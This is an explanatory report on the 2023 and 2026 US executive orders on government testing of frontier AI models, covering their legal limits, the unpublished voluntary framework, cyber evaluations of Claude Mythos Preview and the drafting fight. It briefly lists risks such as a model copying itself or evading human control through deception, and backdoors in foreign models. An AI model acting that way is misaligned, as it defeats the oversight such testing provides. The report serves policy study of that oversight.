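# Executive orders on evaluating frontier AI models, and how far they are carried out

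## Background: executive orders and the testing of frontier models

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president of the United States to federal agencies. Two presidents have used one to set up government testing of the most capable AI models. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump signed his own, Executive Order 14409, in June 2026. Under it, developers may let the government examine certain models before release, on terms that agencies had sixty days to design. In August 2026 a White House official confirmed that those terms, the "voluntary framework", were final, but the White House did not publish them.

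Anyone can read an executive order, but it is much harder to find out what agencies have done about it. The implementation gap is the difference between what an order announces and what agencies have put into operation, or can show they have done.

### What a president can do by order

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. In *Executive Orders*, a legal primer written for Congress, Richards (2021) explains that the power is widely accepted anyway, but that an order has legal force only if it draws on some other authority. That authority is either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, such as command of the armed forces, or a power that Congress has delegated by statute. Orders on domestic matters rarely rely on the Constitution alone.

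The leading case on the limits of executive orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it, and Truman had in effect made a law by himself. Judges still use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which ranks presidential power by what Congress has done. That power is strongest where Congress has authorised the act, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the act goes against Congress's will. Congress has passed no law requiring a licence to release an AI model, so an order to submit models for testing, with no statute behind it, would at best fall into the uncertain middle category.

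A president can tell an agency to build a test, because the agency works for him, but he needs a statute to make a private company take it. Richards's example is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give defence contracts priority and allocate materials. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, and Biden relied on it in 2023 to make AI developers report to the government. Trump's 2026 order imposes no such duty, and under one of its clauses the testing provisions cannot be read as authority for a compulsory licence.

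An order also cannot give an agency more money for the work it assigns, because Congress controls federal spending. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that Trump's order withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities was unconstitutional, since Congress had never authorized the president to put that condition on the grants.

An executive order stays in force when the president who signed it leaves office, but any successor can revoke it for any reason by signing another one. Richards gives the example of a small rule requiring federal contractors to post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. An AI developer deciding how much to invest in a government testing scheme has reason to consider that a later president could revoke the order behind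 it.

### The closing clauses

Executive orders usually end with standard clauses that directly affect how much of the order agencies carry out. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), these clauses are in section 5.

Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so they cannot take a step that a statute forbids. A companion clause preserves the existing legal authority of each agency and its head, so a decision that Congress left to a cabinet secretary remains the secretary's. An agency whose lawyers have doubts can cite this wording to narrow a task or go slowly. The wording does not always protect the order itself in court. Take Care's *Santa Clara v. Trump and the Perils of the Gestural Presidency*, a legal commentary on the litigation over the sanctuary order, describes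 how Judge Orrick read that order in light of the president's and attorney general's public statements about it. Courts can thus consider what officials say about a scheme as well as its disclaimers.

The work is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning that it depends on money Congress has already voted. The only cost the order assigns is that of printing the order itself, which the Department of War must pay. The funding condition could affect the clearinghouse that the Treasury was given thirty days to form, which coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for a clearinghouse in its budget for fiscal year 2027. It may still have been formed, but the Treasury would have had to find the staff and money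 elsewhere.

Finally, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so no company or citizen can sue under it if an agency misses a deadline. Richards notes that people can still challenge what an agency does under an order if the action conflicts with a statute. Pressure on agencies to do what the order requires has to come from the White House, Congress or the press.

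### Frontier models and how testers examine them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. The 2026 order adds a legal category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it.

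One test of a model's cyber skills is the "capture the flag" task, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester sets up a small server with a security flaw and hides a secret text, the flag, where an ordinary visitor cannot read it. The model gets a command line and an instruction to retrieve the flag. Returning the right text shows that the model found and used the flaw, so testers don't have to judge how convincing its answer sounds. The model's score is the share of tasks it solves. The UK government's AI Security Institute sorts such tasks by difficulty. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI developer Anthropic announced a year later, solved 73% of them.

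A flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion involves dozens of linked steps. The Institute therefore also built a simulated company network in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that it tested completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A later version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, completed it in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in the Institute's April tests the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

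Ten attempts is a small sample, and some of the jump from three to six could be luck. But the research group Epoch AI also found the later version much stronger than the earlier one when it pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks. This matters for any government testing scheme because a result applies only to the version tested and the amount of computing it was given. If a developer keeps training a model after handing over a copy, it will release a version that the government has not examined.

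Four government bodies recur in the American story:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models by agreement with their developers. It is part of the Commerce Department, and until 2025 its name was the US AI Safety Institute.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, is the country's signals-intelligence agency. Its director decides which models are covered under the 2026 order.
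- ONCD, the Office of the National Cyber Director, coordinates cyber policy from within the White House. The agencies that write the framework must consult the director.
- BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers export controls for the Commerce Department. The 2026 order does not mention it, but export controls are a power that the government already holds by statute.

Some government testing of frontier models predates the June order. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the government's standards agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The trade publication PPC Land reports that in May 2026 the administration also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release assessment. A government test of a new model in autumn 2026 is therefore not by itself evidence that the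 June order has taken effect.

### Why Mythos alarmed officials

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

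After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. Models' ability to write exploits improved more sharply than their ability to find flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Anthropic's previous best model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. A thousand runs against OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, nobody can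 tell from a developer's plans which models will be dangerous, so the models have to be tested.

Outsiders could at first check little of what Anthropic said about its own product, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on exploits, with a range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also given out up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models with the same funding might have found many of the same bugs. Mythos found one minor flaw for the maintainers of curl, a heavily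 audited piece of networking software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the capabilities were more than hype, and that wide release would force everybody to repair software much faster.

Without waiting for that review, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the chief executives of the largest banks in April to warn them about the model. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces the Treasury Secretary's concern partly to warnings about the systems that move money between banks, where an outage would leave them unable to send payments. The Federal Reserve then went at least three months without access to the model, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), while other institutions were using it to find and patch weaknesses. Anthropic had chosen eleven launch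 partners and more than forty other organisations to receive the model.

This was awkward for an administration that had promised to keep government out of AI development. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the June order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach and said Mythos had partly inspired an earlier draft. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, also thought that concern over the model had sped up the order.

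### From the 2023 order to an unpublished framework

The main dates are these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it, as part of a batch of first-day rescissions.
- 23 July 2025: The White House releases its AI Action Plan, which calls for removing regulations that hold back American AI.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview.
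- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, after shelving a more demanding draft in May.
- 1 August 2026: The sixty-day deadline for the NSA's threshold and the voluntary framework expires.
- 3 August 2026: A White House official confirms that the framework is final.

Anthropic released Mythos 5, a somewhat stronger model, a week after the signing. The agencies still had more than seven weeks to decide what counted as covered.

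The evidence for the August entry is thin. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the official who spoke to reporters gave no details of the framework's contents but said the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the deadline had been met but could not learn who had seen the document. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, found that the testing metrics and starting date were also undisclosed. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no change. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered.

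The agencies may have done work that the public cannot see. The order classifies the NSA's benchmarking process, so we would expect no public sign of it whether or not it exists. The order does not classify the voluntary framework, so the lack of public information about it is harder to interpret. Anthropic faced a similar problem in April, when it had thousands of flaws that it could not safely describe. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings so that outsiders could later confirm it had held them at the time. Outsiders have no such way to check an unnamed official's claim that a document is finished. Which parts of the announced system exist, and how would someone outside the government know?

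## What the 2023 and 2026 orders tell agencies to do

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 contains the entire 2026 testing scheme and takes up less than a page of the Federal Register. Its opening paragraph names the responsible officials and gives them sixty days. Clause (a) covers measuring models, clause (b) the access developers may give the government, and clause (c) licensing.

### Who must act and who must only be consulted

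Three officials must carry out section 3: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce acting through the director of NIST, but they don't have to follow the advice they receive. The Commerce Department already tests frontier models through CAISI, yet it has only an advisory role in designing the new system.

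Commerce has no stated part in deciding which models the system covers. Clause (a) gives that decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. The Treasury has no stated part in it either, although it helps to build the benchmarking process.

### Clause (a): the classified benchmark

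A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score different models. Clause (a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn how its model scored without seeing the tasks.

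It is less clear who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. Read strictly, the clause has the NSA's director choose the threshold, while clause (b) has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their own model meets it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a critical legal essay, treats the NSA as responsible for both steps. That is the natural assumption, since the NSA is likely to hold the test, but the text would also allow another agency to apply the NSA's threshold.

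The White House fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, raises a further possibility. It describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies would run the tests themselves and that some of their staff would need access to classified material. The law firm Skadden seems to have expected something similar. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advised developers to begin internal assessments and to consider whether their staff had the necessary security clearances.

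### Clause (b): the voluntary framework

Clause (b) tells the same three officials to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. Under it, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

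Agencies must "develop and maintain" the benchmark, but they only have to "design" the framework. A finished document satisfies clause (b), even if no company ever uses it. A White House official confirmed in August that the framework was final, which is all the clause requires.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days for access but no minimum, so a single day would satisfy its wording. The period also ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and the public release. Press reports of a 30-day review before public release were therefore inaccurate, as Just Security pointed out.

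If a developer with a nearly finished model decides to take part, it asks whether the model is covered. The order sets no time limit for the answer. Someone has to run the benchmark on the model to find out, but the order's safeguards for the developer (confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, limits on use) appear only in the sentence about access to models already covered. If the model is covered, the developer may provide access for 30 days, and the order does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the model or a login to the developer's servers.

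Suppose officials then discover that the model can write working attacks on software hospitals use. Section 3 gives them no power to delay the release or demand a fix, and it doesn't instruct them to warn the hospitals. They can try to persuade the developer and argue about who should be a trusted partner, but the developer can still release the model on the planned date.

### Clause (c): no licence under this section

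Under clause (c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of such a power, but the clause does not stop it from using a power it holds under another law, such as export control law. The White House fact sheet leaves out the words "in this section", which makes the promise sound wider than it is.

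The drafters also gave up very little by including it because, as Just Security observes, the order invokes no statute that could have supported a licensing system.

### What the 2026 order leaves open

The order specifies who sets the threshold, what kind of capability counts, and the maximum time the government may have a model. It also makes the benchmark secret, but leaves nearly everything else to the agencies. In July, the Congressional Research Service listed details that the order does not specify, starting with the definition of a covered frontier model. It also found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work of building a benchmark, what resources they would have, and how agencies would pay for the cybersecurity tools that the order promises to states and local authorities.

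The order's deadlines were out of sequence. Section 2 gave CISA 30 days, until 2 July, to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models "where appropriate", but that category was not due to be defined until 1 August.

Besides the definition, the order also omits any description of the tests, any consequence for a bad result and any duty to publish. Some of these omissions are normal, because the order could not describe tests that agencies had yet to design, and publishing a cyber benchmark would let developers train their models on the answers. The think tank IAPS accordingly treated the question of which models qualify as one for implementation. But the drafters could have stated in a sentence each whether agencies should publish the framework and what should happen when a model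 does badly, since neither decision required technical work.

The Congressional Research Service was concerned that the finished system might miss some models or risks, because major developers might decline to join, the agencies might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short. It also noted that if the scheme works, federal computers will hold sensitive details of the most capable models, which makes those computers a target for attackers.

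### The 2023 order

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, compared with three for Trump's. The provisions on testing frontier models in Biden's order are mostly in sections 4.1 and 4.2, and they depend on the order's own definition.

That definition is of a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data, useful in many contexts, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to do these things, even if the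 developer has added safeguards. Trump's order does not settle whether testers should measure a model with its safeguards on or off, although this could determine which side of a cyber threshold the model falls on.

Section 4.1 gave the Commerce Department, through NIST, 270 days to write guidelines for "red-teaming", in which testers look for flaws in a system, often by acting as attackers. NIST also had to start producing benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had the same 270 days to plan its own tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats, and to build them as far as its budget allowed. It had to design them for systems somewhat more capable than those of the day, so that the tools would not be out of date when finished.

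Section 4.2 is about companies, and here Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require developers to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- current and planned training of dual-use foundation models;
- who held the finished models' weights, and how they protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, with any measures taken in response.

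Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Commerce was to decide which models and clusters the rules applied to. Until it did, the order applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Section 4.2 required companies to report on tests but not to run any. Until NIST wrote its guidelines, developers had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, or a model's ability to copy itself. Neither section told an agency to examine a model before its release. The government's early access to models came from NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, not from a duty in the order.

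Section 12 of Biden's order created a White House AI Council, with 28 named officials besides its chair, to coordinate the "timely implementation" of AI policies, including those in the order. Trump's order has no equivalent and does not require any agency to report that it has finished a task.

The table compares the frontier-model provisions of the two orders.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023), sections 4.1 and 4.2 | Executive Order 14409 (2026), section 3 |
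|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Dual-use foundation model"; until Commerce set its own conditions, more than 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | "Covered frontier model"; the NSA's director sets the threshold |
| Risks tested | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; influence on events; self-replication; evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
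| Tester | Developers, following NIST guidelines; the Department of Energy builds tools of its own | Not named; the Treasury, NSA and CISA develop the process |
| Timing | Reporting rule within 90 days, guidelines within 270; no link to a model's release date | Benchmark and framework within 60 days; access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Duty on companies | Report training plans, protection of weights and red-team results | None |
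| Legal basis | Defense Production Act, for the reports | No statute named |
| Sanction | None stated | None stated |
| Publication | Guidelines meant for industry to use; no duty to publish companies' reports | Benchmark classified; no duty to publish the framework or any result |
| Funding | Existing appropriations | Existing appropriations |

The 2023 order covered more dangers and placed a legal duty on companies, but it did not tie that duty to a model's release. The 2026 order focuses on the weeks before release, when a warning would be most useful, but it covers only one kind of danger and makes participation voluntary for companies. Neither order provides for what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous.

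### The Action Plan and the national security memorandum

Between the two orders, the Trump administration's July 2025 plan set out a different arrangement for testing, with the Commerce Department in charge. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an unofficial archive copy of the plan. One of the plan's two passages on evaluation is about building up the field in general. It recommends guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, investment in secure places to test new systems, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can compare methods.

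The second passage, on national security, recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks. The rationale is that American companies are ahead, so what their models can do now shows what foreign adversaries will have later. CAISI would also examine adversaries' models for weaknesses such as hidden backdoors. These are all "recommended policy actions" without deadlines, and they rely on the companies' cooperation.

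CAISI had by then received similar instructions from its own department. In June 2025, according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's primary government contact for AI testing and told it to carry out unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists some results of this work, including published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3, done with the UK's AI Security Institute.

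Trump's June order does not mention CAISI or withdraw any of these tasks. Secrecy may explain part of the change, because Lutnick had assigned CAISI unclassified evaluations and the new benchmark is classified. A developer with a new model therefore has an official point of contact in one department and an invitation to approach a group of others, and the order does not explain how the two arrangements relate.

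The move towards the security agencies went further three days after the order, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to fifteen officials, not including the Secretary of Commerce. The memorandum is about AI that the military and the intelligence agencies use themselves, so officials test whether a model is reliable and controllable enough for soldiers and intelligence officers to depend on. Evaluations under section 3 of the order are meant to find out what an attacker could do with a model.

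Several of the memorandum's provisions could nevertheless help with frontier testing. Within 90 days, officials had to draw up a plan for computing facilities that includes a "test range" for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. Within 120 days, which ran out in early October, the security agencies had to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-team exercises, arranged through the NSA's AI Security Center. By the same date, the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. The White House would review these "prior to publication, where appropriate", so the memorandum allows some test methods to be made public, a possibility that section 3 of the order does not mention.

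The administration still preferred cooperation in the autumn. On 29 September it presented another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Two readings of the 2026 text

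Commentators who agreed on what section 3 contains drew very different conclusions from it. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) takes the more favourable view, that the order lays the groundwork for proper oversight and lacks only the power to make companies take part. The essay begins with an idea then circulating in Washington, that the government should approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But a drug is a known compound that behaves in much the same way each time, while a model's behaviour changes with further training, the way people use it and the software it connects to. For many harms, experts do not even agree on how to measure the risk.

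The essay argues that cybersecurity is an exception because a model either exploits a real software flaw or it doesn't. Regulators can build a threshold on a test with such clear results, and the order tells the NSA to do so. Making the threshold binding is still a political choice, and it is needed because a voluntary scheme cannot reach a developer that is reckless or decides to stop cooperating. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes a shorter version of the argument and calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation than Biden's order.

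Testers can establish objectively whether a model solved a given task, but how many tasks it must solve before it counts as dangerous, and how much computing power it may use in the attempt, are matters of judgment. It is also hard to call the 2026 order's benchmark sturdier than the 2023 provisions, because the order contains only an instruction to build one. Biden's 2023 order included a numerical threshold and a mandatory duty for companies.

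The less favourable reading is that the gaps are deliberate. When an agency makes a binding rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone affected and responds to them, and people can challenge the result in court. Biden's order used that process for one measure, telling Commerce to propose regulations on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services. Section 3 of the 2026 order does not use it. The agencies design the framework "with AI developers", and the order names no other group.

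"Chokepoint State", an essay in Just Security, describes the order as typical of an administration that governs through broad discretion and avoids rulemaking and the courts. The title refers to control over something others need to get through, in this case early access to the best models. The order does not define "trusted partner", limit how long partners may have a model to themselves, or require that the public ever gets it. The White House and a willing developer could therefore restrict a model to a few partners indefinitely. Large companies might welcome that, since it would give them government approval and put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. The essay cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman as evidence that businesses understood the incentive. The firm noticed that there were no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early.

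Critics with very different politics made a similar complaint. According to a free-market commentary in RealClearMarkets (2026), some gaps are inevitable in a document that directs agencies to act, but these are wide enough to let officials design the vetting process as they like and change it later.

The more pessimistic predictions depend on companies choosing to cooperate, and the "Chokepoint State" essay concedes that the order may have no effect. Still, the second reading describes the text more accurately. If Congress made section 3 compulsory and changed nothing else, a developer would have to submit its model to a secret test without a published standard to meet, a rule about what follows a bad result, or a way to appeal. A workable mandate would need all three as well as the power to compel.

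## How the 2026 order was drafted and contested

Donald Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May 2026 in front of technology executives, but cancelled a few hours beforehand. He signed it in private on 2 June, after cutting the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. The May draft leaked, so anyone can compare the two texts. It is harder to establish who asked for which wording, because nearly everyone who described the negotiations to reporters did so anonymously.

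### How presidents usually issue orders

President Kennedy set the normal drafting procedure in a 1962 executive order. An agency that wants an order sends a draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with a letter explaining the draft's purpose, effect and relationship to existing law. If OMB's director approves, the draft goes to the Attorney General, who checks its form and legality. According to Richards, OMB also gathers comments and suggested wording from other interested agencies.

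*By Executive Order* (Rudalevige, 2021), the standard study of how executive orders are produced, found that agencies propose the vast majority of orders and then negotiate over the text across the executive branch. It covers more than 500 orders going back to the 1930s, and over 200 more that officials negotiated but no president issued. Yeatman's *Is Presidential Administration Harder for Republican Presidents?*, part of a symposium on the book, highlights its account of OMB's "central clearance", which helps determine whether a draft reaches the president.

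This procedure affects what happens after the signing. Agencies that have argued over an order's text know what they are expected to do, but they may have agreed to it only because the wording left their dispute unresolved.

The 2026 order went through at least part of the usual bargaining. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the language. But the order's few main advocates and the man who nearly stopped it were all senior people close to the president.

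### From Mythos to a draft

The Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a security framework for AI by late April. The earliest reported version was narrower than section 3 of the eventual order, because it would have had the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. One of two unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said the work had begun before Anthropic announced Mythos. The office met with technology and security companies, then with trade groups, in the last week of April.

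White House officials also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cites the New York Times, one option was a working group of executives and officials to design a review of all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block their release, and section 3 ended up close to that position.

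On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went much further, saying on television that the administration might require future models to go through a process until "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took her post as a sign that a drug-style approval system was unlikely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile spoken of balancing innovation with safety, and said the government would "make sure that things stay safe".

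The drafters had ruled out a licensing system by the time the text was ready. On Tuesday 19 May the White House shared a summary with industry, and the next day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers would share models "at least 90 days" before public release. The leaked draft has "up to 90 days" before release to trusted partners. Either the drafters changed the wording late or the summary was wrong. A developer reading the Axios report would have expected to wait at least three months, but the draft set no minimum.

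### The cancelled ceremony

On Wednesday, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on Thursday afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Most accounts centre on David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until late March and still advised him. Three officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had briefed Sacks on the draft. He had signalled that he could accept it, according to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder. On Wednesday night he began to object that a voluntary system might become mandatory, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. A senior White House official told Politico that he did so "unbeknownst to anybody,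 his own staff included". *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites two further unnamed sources for his intervention. Sacks did not respond to its request for comment.

The part that other technology executives played is less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor had sources who said that Musk and others found allies on the National Economic Council, which Hassett himself led, and on the vice president's staff. Musk publicly called the account of his role false and said that he still did not know what the order contained, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

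Explaining the delay, Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He did not specify which ones, but he worried that the order would get in the way of the American lead over China. Four unnamed people told Politico that the absence of several chief executives, invited at short notice, had contributed to the delay. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a dismissive term for people who fear catastrophe from AI). The Decoder attributed the "doomers" remark to a government official, although Axios had described the speaker only as a source familiar with the matter.

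Trump could have had all of these reasons. The evidence for Sacks's call is good by the standards of White House reporting, but it does not establish that the call alone changed Trump's mind.

### Twelve days to a signature

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross tried to revive the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI firms helped them by telling the administration that models were only getting more powerful, so it could not delay forever. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Trump met his advisers, with Sacks on the phone, and that night he approved a 30-day limit because he felt enough of the industry supported it. Aides settled the final wording on Tuesday morning.

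*Trump signs order designed to give government early look* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026), in the Washington Post, gives much the same account and also places Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at the meeting. Both reports rely on unnamed people, possibly some of the same ones, so their agreement is only modest confirmation. One person also told WIRED that there was a foreign-policy reason to settle the matter, because Bessent wanted to explore a similar framework with China and those talks had been on hold until the administration decided its domestic policy.

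Trump signed the order without a ceremony this time, although he often invites the press to watch. The public reactions that day are better evidence than the accounts of the meeting because they came from named sources. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" that would let laboratories take part without delaying their releases. He said he did not expect Trump to allow a licensing system, but that "bureaucratic mission creep is always a danger". Anthropic called the order an important step and offered to help carry it out. The lobbying firm BGR was less enthusiastic. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it acknowledged that some would disagree with the 30 days, but called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

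### What each side argued

A model that can find flaws in software helps whoever has it first, and those who wanted the order for security reasons wanted defenders to have such models before attackers did. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to get early access, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026).

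Frazier and Rozenshtein also argued that without an order the government would still intervene, but privately and on terms it set case by case. Kahn describes an example from that spring. The White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but had not applied the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI and British government testers found almost as capable. Frazier and Rozenshtein also expected that a White House without a settled process would overreact to a serious AI-enabled attack. They acknowledge that they were not neutral about the draft, because Frazier had earlier proposed a similar review with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser.

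Sacks thought the greater danger lay abroad. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal review would slow them down and help China. He had also predicted on television in May that Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, so he favoured strengthening American computer systems over constraining American developers. This second argument is a weaker objection to the order than it sounds, because section 2 is about strengthening those systems, and early access to American models would help defenders find what needs repair.

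No wording in the order could have given Sacks the assurance he wanted about a future administration, because any later president can replace an executive order. But withholding the order would not have stopped a later president from issuing a mandatory one, if a statute allowed it.

The laboratories held different views. OpenAI and Anthropic supported voluntary vetting, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in the week before the planned signing that the company wanted to work with the government on safe deployment. But three people told Politico that industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90. A technology industry source told Axios it was unclear whether giving a model to Washington for up to 90 days would prevent a developer from sharing it with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests, and the signed order does not clarify this.

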